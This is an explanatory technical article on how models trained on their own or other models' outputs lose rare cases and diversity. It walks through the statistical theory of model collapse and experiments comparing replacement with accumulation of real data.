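# Self-reinforcing training data and feedback loops in machine learning: effects on model reliability

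## What is a training-data feedback loop, and what makes a model reliable?

A training-data feedback loop occurs when a machine-learning model's outputs or decisions change the data used to train that model or a later one. A machine-learning model is a program that learns patterns from examples instead of following hand-written rules, so changing the examples changes the program. The standard theory of learning from labelled examples assumes that they come from a fixed source that the model cannot affect. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works on predictions that alter what they predict, explains that deployed models often break this assumption.

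A training-data feedback loop isn't always harmful. Fybish and Susnjak give the example of a hospital model that flags a patient as likely to be readmitted soon after discharge. The warning prompts a follow-up visit, the patient stays at home, and the next round of data contains one fewer readmission. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, found that loops can reduce a model's biases as well as preserve or strengthen them. Most concern is about self-reinforcing loops, in which an error or omission in one round makes the same error more likely in the next. These loops can lead to model collapse, in which a model gets worse over successive rounds of training on model output, though researchers define the term in at least eight ways.

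Real data come from people or from measurement, such as a court judgment, a thermometer reading, or a forum post typed by a person. Synthetic data are outputs of a trained model that developers use for training. The distinction is blurred in practice, since a person may draft a page and have a chatbot polish it. In each round of a feedback loop, called a generation, developers train a model, let it produce or influence data, and train the next model on the result.

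### How a generative model learns

A generative model produces new examples of the kind it learned from, such as text, images or sound. It learns a probability distribution, which is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Suppose a collection of one-word weather notes contains "rain" 70 times, "sun" 29 times and "hail" once. A model that has learned the collection well gives these words probabilities of about 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01. Sampling from the model means drawing a word at random with those probabilities, so "hail" comes up about once in a hundred draws.

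A language model does the same with text, usually one word or word fragment at a time. The Indian Express' *ChatGPT's goblin problem* quotes an illustration from OpenAI, the developer of the chatbot ChatGPT: the model has to complete a sentence such as "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". Its early guesses are close to random, and they improve over millions of sentences. Multiplying the probabilities of the successive words gives the probability of a whole passage. In the notation of Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the training texts follow a distribution $p$, the model is an approximation $\hat{p}$, and training lowers the average of

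$$-\log \hat{p}(x)$$

over texts $x$ drawn from $p$. This quantity, the cross-entropy, is a penalty for surprise. With natural logarithms it is 0.7 for an outcome that had a probability of one half under the model and 4.6 for an outcome that had one in a hundred. A rare text therefore costs a lot each time it turns up, but it seldom turns up, and training works on the average.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers build large models in stages. They first collect text and images from across the internet, then curate them by removing duplicates, filtering out harmful material and trying to balance topics and sources. During pretraining, which takes weeks or months, the model processes billions or trillions of examples. The resulting base model can continue almost any text but is awkward to use as an assistant.

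Post-training turns a base model into something people can use. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model further on a smaller set of chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, they reward some of the model's outputs and penalise others. The reward may depend on human raters' preferences or, in mathematics and programming, on a check of whether the answer is right. Post-training used to need a great deal of human labour, but developers now replace part of it with synthetic data. They therefore add model output to training deliberately, in addition to what they collect accidentally from the web.

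### Four routes back into the training data

Model-generated text can enter training data without anyone setting out to make synthetic data. For example, a hairdresser asks a chatbot for a page about winter hair care and posts it on the salon's website. A crawler copies the page into an archive, and a developer downloads the archive to train the next model.

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, analysed 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive that takes a snapshot of the public web about once a month. They estimate that 24 percent of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026 (95 percent interval 22.9 to 24.4), up from almost none before 2022. The share has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, compared with 4.6 points a year in the two years before that.

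Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026) gives a much lower figure, 10 percent of English-language pages in July 2026, using the same archive and one of the same detection programs. The choice of language cannot explain the gap, because Visokay and colleagues find more AI text on English pages than on others, but differences in method probably explain much of it. Pew reports the share of pages that the detector flagged, whereas Visokay and colleagues correct for pages that detectors miss or wrongly flag, and exclude pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text. Pew's higher figure, 35 percent of pages published since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, covers only pages with a machine-readable date. Only 10 to 15 percent of pages have one, and these are not a random subset of the web, according to Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026).

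The share of synthetic text in a developer's training set depends on what the developer keeps, so neither estimate measures it. Visokay and colleagues, for instance, ranked domains by how many other well-linked domains link to them, and found AI text on 27.5 percent of pages in the least connected tier but on 11.6 percent in the most connected one. A developer who favours well-linked sites will therefore take in less AI text.

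Developers also select model output and reuse it on purpose. The RLHF Book, a textbook on post-training, describes rejection sampling, in which developers generate many answers, score them with a second model that predicts human ratings, and fine-tune the original model on only the top answers. OpenAI's guide *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes a related procedure that the company sells to developers, in which the platform samples several responses to each prompt, scores them with a grader and uses the scores to update the model. Whatever the scoring favours becomes more common in the model's output, even if nobody meant to favour it.

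OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026) traces a harmless instance in the company's own models, the growing use of goblins and gremlins in ChatGPT's metaphors. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" rose by 175 percent after the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. It also reports that a "Nerdy" personality that users could select produced 2.5 percent of all responses but 66.7 percent of the goblin mentions, which is nearly eighty times the rate of other responses. In 76.2 percent of the data sets that OpenAI audited, the reward for that personality tended to score answers with goblins or gremlins above answers to the same problem without them. The reward applied to one personality, yet the habit spread to others. OpenAI attributes this to later training, which can carry a rewarded habit into other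 contexts, especially when developers reuse the outputs as fine-tuning or preference data. This is the company's account of its own models, but it fits the way the procedure works.

A feedback loop can also arise without generated text, when a model's decisions determine which data get recorded. For example, a bank that uses a model to decide on loans learns whether applicants repay only if it lends to them, so only approved applicants add cases to the next training set. If the model wrongly rates some group as bad risks, the repayments that would correct it never happen. According to Pagan and colleagues, this kind of loop exists only if entry into the data set depends on the decision. A bank that somehow learned the outcome for every applicant, including those it refused, could retrain repeatedly without creating such a loop.

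Finally, models learn from other models. A retailer that wants a cheap help-desk assistant can collect answers from a large commercial chatbot and fine-tune a small model on them. Developers call this distillation, with the large model as the teacher and the small one as the student. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some researchers have produced highly capable models this way from as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation counts as a training-data feedback loop even if the student's output never returns to the teacher, because one model's output has changed what a later model learns from. The output often does return indirectly, because the retailer's help pages also end up on the web, where developers collect training data.

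### What reliability means

Developers usually begin by measuring test error, a model's average error on real data that it did not see in training. A low average can hide errors on rare cases, such as an uncommon disease, a minority dialect, or a legal question that comes up once in ten years. These cases make up the tail of the data distribution. The invented figures below are for a test with 990 common cases and 10 rare ones.

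| | Common cases right (of 990) | Rare cases right (of 10) | Average accuracy | Accuracy on rare cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 940 | 10 | 95.0% | 100% |
| Later generation, common cases unchanged | 940 | 0 | 94.0% | 0% |
| Later generation, common cases slightly better | 950 | 0 | 95.0% | 0% |

If a model starts getting all ten rare cases in a test of 1,000 wrong, its accuracy falls by one percentage point, and ten more correct answers on common cases would offset the fall. Even without that offset, the fall could be mistaken for noise, because chance alone typically moves an accuracy of 95 percent by about 0.7 points on a fresh random sample of 1,000 cases. But the model has become useless to the ten people behind the rare cases, so accuracy on rare cases needs to be measured separately.

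Calibration is agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. In the standard example, which Kalai and colleagues use, it rains on about 70 percent of the days for which a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70 percent chance of rain. Calibration does not imply skill. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who gives a 30 percent chance every day is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone distinguish wet days from dry ones. Base models are often well calibrated after pretraining because the cross-entropy loss penalizes misplaced confidence, but post-training can worsen their calibration. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show good calibration before reinforcement learning and worse calibration after it.

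Factual accuracy is the share of a model's statements about the world that are true. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model in 2025, for Kalai's birthday three times, requesting an answer only if the date was known, and got three different wrong dates. They attribute such errors to facts that are rare in the training data. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, they prove that a calibrated base model must err at a rate of at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training data. If 20 percent of birthdays appear once, the model should be expected to answer at least 20 percent of birthday questions falsely. The proof assumes that the training text has no errors, but real text does, and models also reproduce some of them. A model can avoid false answers by responding "I don't know", but it would be useless if it always did so.

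Diversity of output is the range of different outputs a model produces when sampled repeatedly. A model that answered every request for a bedtime story with the same competent story would make no mistakes in the ordinary sense, but a school using it would soon notice the repetition. Diversity and accuracy can conflict. Kalai and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that, for broad classes of languages, any model that goes beyond its training examples will either produce some invalid output or fail to cover the full range of valid output.

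Testing models separately does not show whether their errors are independent. Suppose three models each answer 10 percent of yes-or-no questions wrongly, and a user trusts the majority answer. If the errors are independent, at least two models are wrong together on 2.8 percent of questions, so the vote removes most of the errors. If all three fail on the same questions, the majority is still wrong on 10 percent, although each model's own test error is the same in both cases.

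### Narrow data that no model produced

Data can be narrow before any model touches them. People in some countries and professions write far more of the web than others, and filters that developers apply with good intentions can remove more of one kind of writing than of another. No synthetic data are involved, yet the effect on what a model learns is similar: some cases become rarer in the training set than in the world, or vanish from it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that current systems perform worse in languages with little presence in their training data. *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect* (2024) describes the extreme case, in which one class dominates the data so heavily that the best classifier, judged by average error, assigns every new example to it. (Philosophers have a name for a human counterpart, the epistemic bubble, in which relevant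 sources are missing by omission.)

A feedback loop can then amplify the narrowness. Pagan and colleagues discuss speech-recognition products such as Amazon's Alexa, which work less well for non-native speakers. Some of those speakers stop using the product, so the recordings collected for the next model come increasingly from native speakers. In a hypothetical example, if a product starts with 900 native and 100 non-native users, and half of the remaining non-native users leave in each generation, their share of the recordings falls from 10 percent to 5.3 percent and then to 2.7 percent, and the model gets worse for those who stay. The developer may have trouble noticing this. If the test recordings also come from current users, the people the product serves badly disappear from the test too, and average accuracy may even rise.

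## Why does a model trained on its own output lose information?

In the simplest training-data feedback loop, developers use real data only to train the first model. They generate a synthetic data set from that model, train a second model on that set alone, and repeat the process, so each new data set replaces all earlier data. Each later model can learn about the world only what the previous model's output contains. If a fact is missing from that output, no later model can recover it. Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, call this arrangement unlikely in practice but useful as a worst case, and most of the theory of model collapse starts from it.

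### Three sources of error

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) attribute the loss to errors from finite sampling, limited expressive power and imperfect training.

"AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data" describes finite sampling as the primary source of error. Any generated data set is a random sample of the model's possible outputs, so its proportions differ a little from the model's probabilities, and some rare outputs are missing. The error shrinks as the data set grows and would vanish with infinitely many samples.

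A model with limited expressive power cannot represent the true distribution, however much data it gets. Suppose half of a shop's parcels arrive after about two days and the other half after about ten. A single bell curve fitted to the delivery times peaks at six days, when hardly any parcels arrive. Imperfect training can occur even when the model is flexible enough and the data are unlimited. The learning procedure may favour some solutions over others, or the developer may have chosen an objective that does not quite reward the right answer.

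In a loop, each model learns its predecessor's errors as if they were facts. In the parcel example, the second generation learns from delivery times that the first model generated, which cluster around six days. A single bell curve fits those times perfectly, so limited expressive power does no further damage. But the two original peaks are gone for good, and finite sampling distorts the curve again in every generation. A more flexible model would have kept both peaks, but Shumailov and colleagues warn that flexibility can also make matters worse, because a flexible model may reproduce chance features of its sample and pass them on.

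### How a counting model forgets rare items

Finite sampling is enough to cause collapse by itself. Consider a model that learns by counting: if an item makes up 3 percent of the training set, the model produces it 3 percent of the time. Suppose that an item has a true probability of 1 in 1,000 and that each training set contains 1,000 samples. The chance that the item is missing from the first set is

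$$\left(1-\frac{1}{1000}\right)^{1000}\approx 0.37.$$

An item expected to appear once in a training sample has a 37 percent chance of being missing from it. If it is missing, the model gives it a probability of zero, and no later training set can contain it. If it is present, it may appear once (a 37 percent chance), twice (18 percent) or more often (8 percent), and that count becomes its expected count in the next sample. The chance that the item has disappeared rises to about 53 percent after two generations and 84 percent after ten.

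The item's average probability over many runs of the loop nevertheless stays at 1 in 1,000. In the 16 percent of runs where the item survives ten generations, it is on average about six times as common as it should be, which offsets the runs where it disappears. The counting model therefore has no bias against rare items, but it loses them because an item cannot return once its count reaches zero.

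More common items last longer. An item that starts at 10 in 1,000 disappears within ten generations in only about 18 percent of runs. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally found in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) that the time a model takes to forget a word is roughly proportional to the number of times the word occurred in the original text.

If the loop runs long enough, only one item is left. Seddik and colleagues call this total collapse and prove that it is certain when each generation trains only on its predecessor's output. They prove that the chance of ending on a given item equals its original probability. A loop that started from the weather notes described earlier would eventually produce only "rain" in 70 percent of runs and only "hail" in 1 percent.

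Overall diversity declines much more slowly than rare items disappear. Seddik and colleagues track the probability that two random outputs of the model are the same item. If $S_0$ is this probability under the true distribution and $S_m$ its expected value after $m$ generations with $n$ samples each, then

$$1-S_m=\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^m(1-S_0).$$

The left-hand side is the chance that two outputs differ. With 1,000 samples per generation, it falls by about 1 percent in ten generations and takes nearly 700 generations to halve. The one-in-a-thousand item usually vanishes within the first ten generations, but a developer who monitored only this figure would notice almost nothing during that time.

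How worrying this is for large language models depends on what counts as the sample size. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) argue that popular accounts exaggerate the danger. They point out that the time to total collapse in the counting model grows in proportion to the amount of data. Public text contains roughly a quadrillion tokens (words or word fragments), so by their estimate developers could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of total collapse. But a phrase that occurs only once in that text can still vanish in the next generation, however large the collection is. Seddik and colleagues note that even a huge collection holds few examples of what follows most specific strings of words. Their model probably overstates this problem because it treats every string separately, whereas a real language model can apply what it learned from one sentence to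 similar ones.

### How a bell curve narrows and drifts

A second example involves continuous quantities such as heights. A Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, is defined by its mean, which is its centre, and its variance, which is the average squared distance from the centre. Suppose a program draws 100 values from a Gaussian, estimates the mean and variance with the standard unbiased formulas, draws 100 new values from the curve with those estimates, and repeats this for 100 generations.

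Because the formulas are unbiased, the expected variance never changes, but in a typical run the variance falls to about 36 percent of its original value after 100 generations. Each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1 and usually lies within about 14 percent of 1. A 14 percent rise followed by a 14 percent fall leaves the variance about 2 percent lower after two generations, since 1.14 × 0.86 is 0.98. The typical variance therefore falls by about 1 percent per generation. The expected variance stays the same because in about a quarter of runs the variance ends up above its original value, sometimes far above.

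Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance goes to zero with probability 1 as the number of generations grows. According to Suresh and colleagues, this takes on the order of $n$ generations when each generation draws $n$ samples.

The mean drifts at the same time. In each generation it misses the previous mean by a random amount, and the expected square of that amount is the current variance divided by 100. Since the expected variance stays at its original value $\sigma_0^2$, the expected squared drift after 100 generations is

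$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\mu_{100}-\mu_0)^2\right]=100\times\frac{\sigma_0^2}{100}=\sigma_0^2,$$

or one original variance. If the curve started out describing adult heights with a mean of 170 cm and a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 10 cm, the typical standard deviation would have fallen to about 6 cm and the mean would have moved by something like 10 cm in one direction or the other.

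Systematic errors add up faster than random ones. A hundred random errors of 1 cm partly cancel and come to about 10 cm, while a hundred 1 cm errors in the same direction come to a metre. In *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, Xu, He and Cheng (2025) study how quickly the synthetic data set would have to grow to keep the accumulated error bounded. If the estimates are unbiased, its size must grow faster than linearly with the number of generations, and substantial bias requires still faster growth. When only the mean is unknown, doubling the data set each generation keeps the expected squared error below twice that of the first model. But doubling soon becomes impractical, because the thirtieth synthetic set would be about a billion times the size of the original.

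*Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) explains the loss by definition. A model's own output contains no new evidence about the world, so the paper counts any change in the model's predictions after training on that output as forgetting. It calls this explanation tautological. The definition explains why the loop has no tendency to improve, but a changed prediction can still be better by chance. In Xu and colleagues' example with an unknown mean, if both data sets are the same size, the second generation's estimate is closer to the truth than the first's about 35 percent of the time.

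### A general result for maximum likelihood

Developers usually train generative models by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameters that make the training data most probable, or equivalently, minimising the average cross-entropy on those data. In *Lost in Retraining* (2025; published in *Physical Review Letters* in May 2026), Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi prove that for a wide class of models, repeating this procedure on a model's own output always ends in collapse.

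The class consists of exponential families, distributions for which a few averages contain everything a sample can reveal about the parameters. For a series of coin tosses, the share of heads is such an average, since the order of the tosses adds nothing. Statisticians call these quantities sufficient statistics. In an exponential family, maximum likelihood sets the parameters so that the model's expected statistics equal the averages in its training data. If $\bar\phi_t$ is the average of a statistic in generation $t$, then the next generation's average satisfies

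$$\mathbb{E}\left[\bar\phi_{t+1}\mid\bar\phi_t\right]=\bar\phi_t.$$

Each statistic is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value always equals its present value. Jangjoo and colleagues assume that each statistic also has an upper and a lower limit. A martingale between fixed limits must eventually settle. It can settle only where random sampling no longer changes it, which happens when every output in the sample has the same value of the statistic.

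A standard model from physics, which can be pictured as rows of 20 switches, each up or down, illustrates this. If the model has a single parameter for the tendency to be up, and 60 percent of the switches are up at the start, the loop ends with all switches up in 60 percent of runs and all down in the other 40 percent. Simulations suggest that the number of generations this takes grows with the number of switches times the number of samples.

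Collapse can leave more than one possible output. When Jangjoo and colleagues add a parameter for the interaction between switches, the loop can end with a fixed number of switches up, usually close to the number at the start. If that number is 10 out of 20, 184,756 of the roughly one million possible arrangements remain, all equally likely, but the number of switches that are up no longer varies. They also find that models with more parameters lose diversity faster.

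The theorem covers only loops that use plain maximum likelihood and no outside data. The outcome can change if developers add real data or a penalty that keeps the parameters from becoming extreme. The theorem does not strictly cover the bell curve, because heights in that model have no upper limit, but the bell curve collapses for much the same reason. The proof also relies on classical statistics, which assumes far fewer parameters than large neural networks have. Jangjoo and colleagues therefore present their result as a starting point for studying such networks.

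### The experiments that made the problem known

Shumailov and colleagues released a preprint in 2023 and published the paper in *Nature* in July 2024. In their main experiment, they fine-tuned OPT-125M, a Meta language model with 125 million parameters, which was small even then, on a collection of Wikipedia text called wikitext2. They measured the model's perplexity, which is the exponential of the average cross-entropy per token. A perplexity of 34 means that the model's average uncertainty is equivalent to a choice among 34 equally likely tokens. Fine-tuning on the real text lowered the perplexity from 115 to 34.

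In one experiment, researchers had a model read each block of 64 tokens in the original text and write the next 64. They fine-tuned a new model on these continuations, repeated the cycle for up to nine generations, and ran the experiment five times. When they kept no original text for later training, the models lost between 20 and 28 perplexity points. When they kept a random tenth of it, the loss was minor. Individual outputs could deteriorate much more. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with muddled remarks about architecture, whereas the ninth-generation model listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

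As Schaeffer and colleagues read the curves in the preprint, perplexity rose at first, then fell, and levelled off at about 12.5 to 50 percent above that of the first model. This is a smaller loss than 20 to 28 points would imply, perhaps because it describes where the curves settled rather than their peak. On either figure, the later models were clearly worse than the first but still predicted Wikipedia text much better than OPT-125M had before any fine-tuning. These results are less dramatic than the headline of *Nature*'s news report, "AI models fed AI-generated data quickly spew nonsense", which Schaeffer and colleagues cite among the alarmed coverage.

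Shumailov and colleagues also used the first model to score the text that later models wrote. Over the generations, more of the text consisted of sequences that the first model considered highly probable, but a small share became so odd that the first model would never have produced it. To check whether repeated phrases were causing the decline, they penalised repetition, and the perplexity doubled compared with the original.

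Two features of this design make it an imperfect test of the theory. The models generated their continuations by beam search, which looks for highly probable sequences instead of drawing at random, so they probably left out rare continuations more often than finite sampling alone would have. But the prompts in every generation came from the original Wikipedia text, so some real information kept entering the loop, which would tend to reduce the loss.

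Shumailov and colleagues found similar patterns in two simpler kinds of model that they trained from scratch. One was the variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress examples into a few numbers and rebuild them, which they tested on handwritten digits. The other was the Gaussian mixture, which describes data as several overlapping bell curves. Later generations of both tended to produce outputs that were likely under the original model. The researchers caution that how quickly models collapse depends on the problem, and that complete collapse may not occur within a few generations.

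Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, ran the loop with image models, training each generation from scratch. They used StyleGAN2 for photographs of faces and a diffusion model, which creates images by removing noise step by step, for handwritten digits. They measured quality by precision, roughly the share of generated images that resemble real ones, and diversity by recall, roughly the share of real variety that the generated images cover. They also used the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures the overall distance between generated and real images, so lower is better.

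With unbiased sampling, precision and recall fell steadily over five generations and FID rose. Faint cross-hatched marks in the first generation's faces grew stronger with each generation until they were obvious. The network's design may cause these marks, in which case they would build up like the systematic 1 cm error in the height example. The handwritten digits grew more alike and were illegible by the tenth generation.

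People usually publish a model's best images or use settings that favour typical, polished results. Alemohammad and colleagues imitated this by making the models sample closer to their most probable outputs. Precision rose, but recall fell faster than it had without this bias, and FID still increased. The digits stayed legible, but the models produced only one version of each numeral.

The earlier bell curve example shows why such selection speeds up the loss of diversity. If the program draws from a curve with only 70 percent of the estimated variance each time, the expected variance after ten generations is 2.8 percent of the original. Without that selection, a typical run would keep about 90 percent of the original variance. Someone looking at the images one at a time might think the models were improving.

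### Eight meanings of "model collapse"

Both teams reported model collapse, or something close to it under another name, but they did not always measure the same thing. Schaeffer and colleagues reviewed 28 papers on model collapse and found eight definitions, which they group into three families. Many of the papers did not state which definition they used.

| Family | Model collapse means that |
|---|---|
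| Test error gets worse | test error rises catastrophically |
| | test error rises at all, compared with training on real data alone |
| | test error grows without limit over the generations |
| The learned distribution loses its shape | variance or diversity shrinks towards zero |
| | whole clusters of real data disappear or blend together |
| | the tail of the real data disappears |
| | outputs appear that the real data would never contain |
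| More data helps less | test error no longer falls with added data at the rate seen for real data |

One experiment can meet some of these definitions and not others. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the OPT-125M models collapsed in the sense that they produced text unlike any real data, but did not show unlimited test error, blended clusters or a lost tail. Their conclusion about the tail is open to doubt, because we would expect a model that is losing its tail to produce a growing share of high-probability text, and an average perplexity that levels off cannot rule out this loss.

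Shumailov and colleagues prove that when a Gaussian is repeatedly refitted to its own samples, its expected distance from the original grows without limit while its variance goes to zero. Schaeffer and colleagues show that the drift of the mean, not the shrinking variance, causes the growing distance. For a Gaussian with a known mean, Xu and colleagues prove that the expected squared error of the variance estimate also grows without limit, even though the variance itself almost always shrinks. With 100 samples per generation, that expected error is about six times the square of the original variance after 100 generations, because a few runs with a very large variance dominate the average.

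Researchers have also drawn opposite conclusions from one graph. In another StyleGAN2 experiment, Alemohammad and colleagues kept all the real photographs in the training set and added a growing pool of images from every earlier generation. Schaeffer and colleagues report that FID doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. Alemohammad and colleagues concluded that a fixed set of real data only delays the decline, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) wrote that the graph fits better with the conclusion that accumulating data avoids collapse. The graph can support either conclusion, depending on how collapse is defined. The doubling is a collapse if any rise in test error counts, but the levelling off means there was none if test error has to grow without limit.

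*Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (Alemohammad et al., 2024) describes the decline as mitigated if performance gets worse than the first generation's but stays within a limit, and as prevented only if performance does not get worse at all.

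## Does keeping real data in the training set prevent the decline?

Keeping the real data usually stops the error from growing without limit, but it does not make synthetic data as useful as real data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared replacement, in which each synthetic data set replaces all earlier data, with accumulation, in which developers keep all earlier data. Under accumulation, the first model trains on real data, and each later model trains on all the data used so far plus a synthetic set from the model before it. If every set is the same size, real data make up half of the second model's training data and a tenth of the tenth model's, and their share continues to fall towards zero.

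Accumulated training sets also grow, so later models might do better only because they have more data. To test this, Gerstgrasser and colleagues included a third regime, in which they discarded all earlier data at each step and generated a synthetic set as large as the accumulated set would have been.

### How errors add up in linear regression

Linear regression predicts a number as a weighted sum of inputs. A model might predict the rent of a flat from ten features, such as its floor area and distance from a station. Linear regression is simple enough that researchers can calculate the error in each regime exactly. Dohmatob, Feng and Kempe did this for the replacement regime earlier in 2024, and Gerstgrasser and colleagues extended their calculation to the other two regimes.

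Suppose there are $d$ inputs and $T$ real examples. Each label (the number to predict) equals the inputs weighted by the true weights $w^*$, plus random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The first model estimates the weights by least squares, which minimises the average squared difference between predictions and labels. Its estimate is $\hat w_1=w^*+e_1$, where $e_1$ is the error caused by noise in the real labels. If the inputs are independent and follow a standard bell curve, the expected squared size of this error is

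$$\mathbb{E}\|e_1\|^2=\frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}.$$

With 10 inputs, 111 examples and a noise variance of 1, this is 10/100, or 0.1. It is also the model's test error, not counting the noise that no model could predict.

In each later generation, the latest model generates new labels for the same 111 sets of inputs, with fresh noise of the same size. Under replacement, the second model is trained only on these labels, so its estimate is $\hat w_1$ plus a new error, or $\hat w_2=w^*+e_1+e_2$. After $n$ generations, the total error is $e_1+e_2+\dots+e_n$. Since the noise is independent, the expected square of this total is $0.1\times n$.

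In the growing all-synthetic regime, the set for generation $n$ is $n$ times as large as the first. The extra labels average out some of the new noise and reduce the expected square of $e_n$ to $0.1/n$. The total is

$$0.1\times\left(1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac1n\right),$$

which grows roughly as the logarithm of $n$. This is much slower than under replacement, but it has no upper limit.

Under accumulation, least squares on the whole pool gives the average of the answers it would give on each set separately, because every set has the same inputs. The $n-1$ older sets average to the previous model, $\hat w_{n-1}$. The new set on its own would give $\hat w_{n-1}+e_n$. The next model is therefore

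$$\hat w_n=\frac{(n-1)\,\hat w_{n-1}+(\hat w_{n-1}+e_n)}{n}=\hat w_{n-1}+\frac{e_n}{n}.$$

The new error counts for only $1/n$ of its size, and its square for $1/n^2$. The total is

$$0.1\times\left(1+\frac14+\frac19+\dots+\frac1{n^2}\right)<0.1\times\frac{\pi^2}{6}\approx 0.164.$$

The error stays below 1.645 times that of the first model, however long the loop runs. The last column of the table gives the error of a model trained only on real examples, as many as the accumulated pool contains.

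| Generation | Replacement | Growing all-synthetic set | Accumulation | Real data only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.29 | 0.155 | 0.009 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.52 | 0.163 | 0.0009 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.75 | 0.164 | 0.00009 |

In this example, the synthetic data never help. A developer who kept the first model and ignored all later data would have an error of 0.1, which is lower than the error with accumulation.

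The limit is not peculiar to linear regression. Dey and Donoho (2024), in *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse*, prove that the same factor applies to a large family of standard statistical models when the data sets are large. Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Collapse or Thrive?*, work out the case of a bell curve with unknown mean and variance. If each generation adds $n$ samples to the pool, the expected variance settles at

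$$\sigma_0^2\times\frac{\sin(\pi/\sqrt n)}{\pi/\sqrt n},$$

where $\sigma_0^2$ is the original variance. With 100 samples per generation, as in the earlier example of adult heights, this is 98.4 percent of the original. The mean drifts by about 1.3 cm, however many generations follow, compared with about 10 cm after 100 generations of replacement.

### Experiments with language, molecules and faces

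Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained language models from scratch on TinyStories, a 470-million-token collection of children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The "real" data in this experiment are therefore synthetic, but they can still stand in for real data because the researchers tested every model on stories from the same collection.

The smallest model, with 9 million parameters, started with a perplexity of about 6.2. By the fourth generation, perplexity had risen to 10.9 under replacement and 8.8 with the growing all-synthetic set, but had fallen to 5.7 under accumulation. Under replacement, it reached 18 by the tenth generation. Three larger models, with up to 126 million parameters, also got worse under replacement and slightly better under accumulation.

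The improvement probably does not mean that the synthetic stories taught the models anything new. Each model made one pass over its training set, so a fourth-generation model under accumulation trained for about four times as many steps as the first. When the researchers trained the small model on a fifth of the stories, making three passes instead of one lowered its cross-entropy from 2.56 to 1.99, a larger gain than accumulation produced in any of their language-model runs.

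The second experiment used GeoDiff, a diffusion model that generates three-dimensional shapes of drug-like molecules. Under replacement, its test loss jumped in the first generation trained on synthetic shapes and then changed little. Under accumulation, the loss stayed roughly constant for eight generations.

Accumulation was less successful with photographs of faces. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained variational autoencoders on CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 pictures of celebrities. Replacement eventually produced a model that could generate only one kind of face. With accumulation, test error rose much more slowly but kept rising. The generated faces still varied in major respects such as gender, but glasses and accessories disappeared. The model could still reproduce glasses and hats accurately from photographs that contained them. The researchers suggest that it still represents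 these details but rarely generates them, because they now occupy a smaller part of the space from which it samples.

It is not known why the results for faces differed from those for text. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also cite a 2023 experiment by Martínez and colleagues, in which another kind of image model, trained on a much smaller data set, deteriorated quickly even though data accumulated. Each generation in that experiment seems to have added twice as much synthetic data as the existing pool contained.

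Kazdan and colleagues used the largest models in these comparisons. They fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, on about 12,500 examples of instructions and responses. Replacing the data again raised the test error over ten generations, while accumulating it did not.

### A small share of flawed data can limit the gain from more data

In *Strong Model Collapse*, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They report that a model can stop improving as its training set grows even if only 1 percent of the data is synthetic, and that mixing in real data does not generally solve the problem.

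Their main result also concerns linear regression. Suppose that a share $p$ of the training labels comes from a flawed source whose weights differ from the true ones by $\delta$. Least squares cannot tell which labels are flawed, so with unlimited data it settles on a compromise, $w^*+p\delta$. In the simple case of independent inputs with unit variance, the squared error is then

$$p^2\|\delta\|^2.$$

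Only a better source or a smaller synthetic share can reduce this error, so adding more data with the same mixture cannot help. Dohmatob and colleagues derive a more general formula that covers finite data sets and adds a term of this kind to the usual components of test error. They define synthetic data as any training data whose distribution differs from that of the test data, so careless human labelling would have the same effect.

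How much this matters depends on the size of the limit. If the flawed source is as inaccurate as the first model in the rent example, with a squared error of 0.1, a half-synthetic training set cannot bring the error below 0.025, which about 400 real examples alone would achieve. With 10 percent synthetic data the limit is 0.001, equivalent to about 10,000 real examples, and with 1 percent it is 0.00001, equivalent to about a million. The claim about 1 percent is correct, but in a small problem like this one a developer would need a very large data set to notice the limit.

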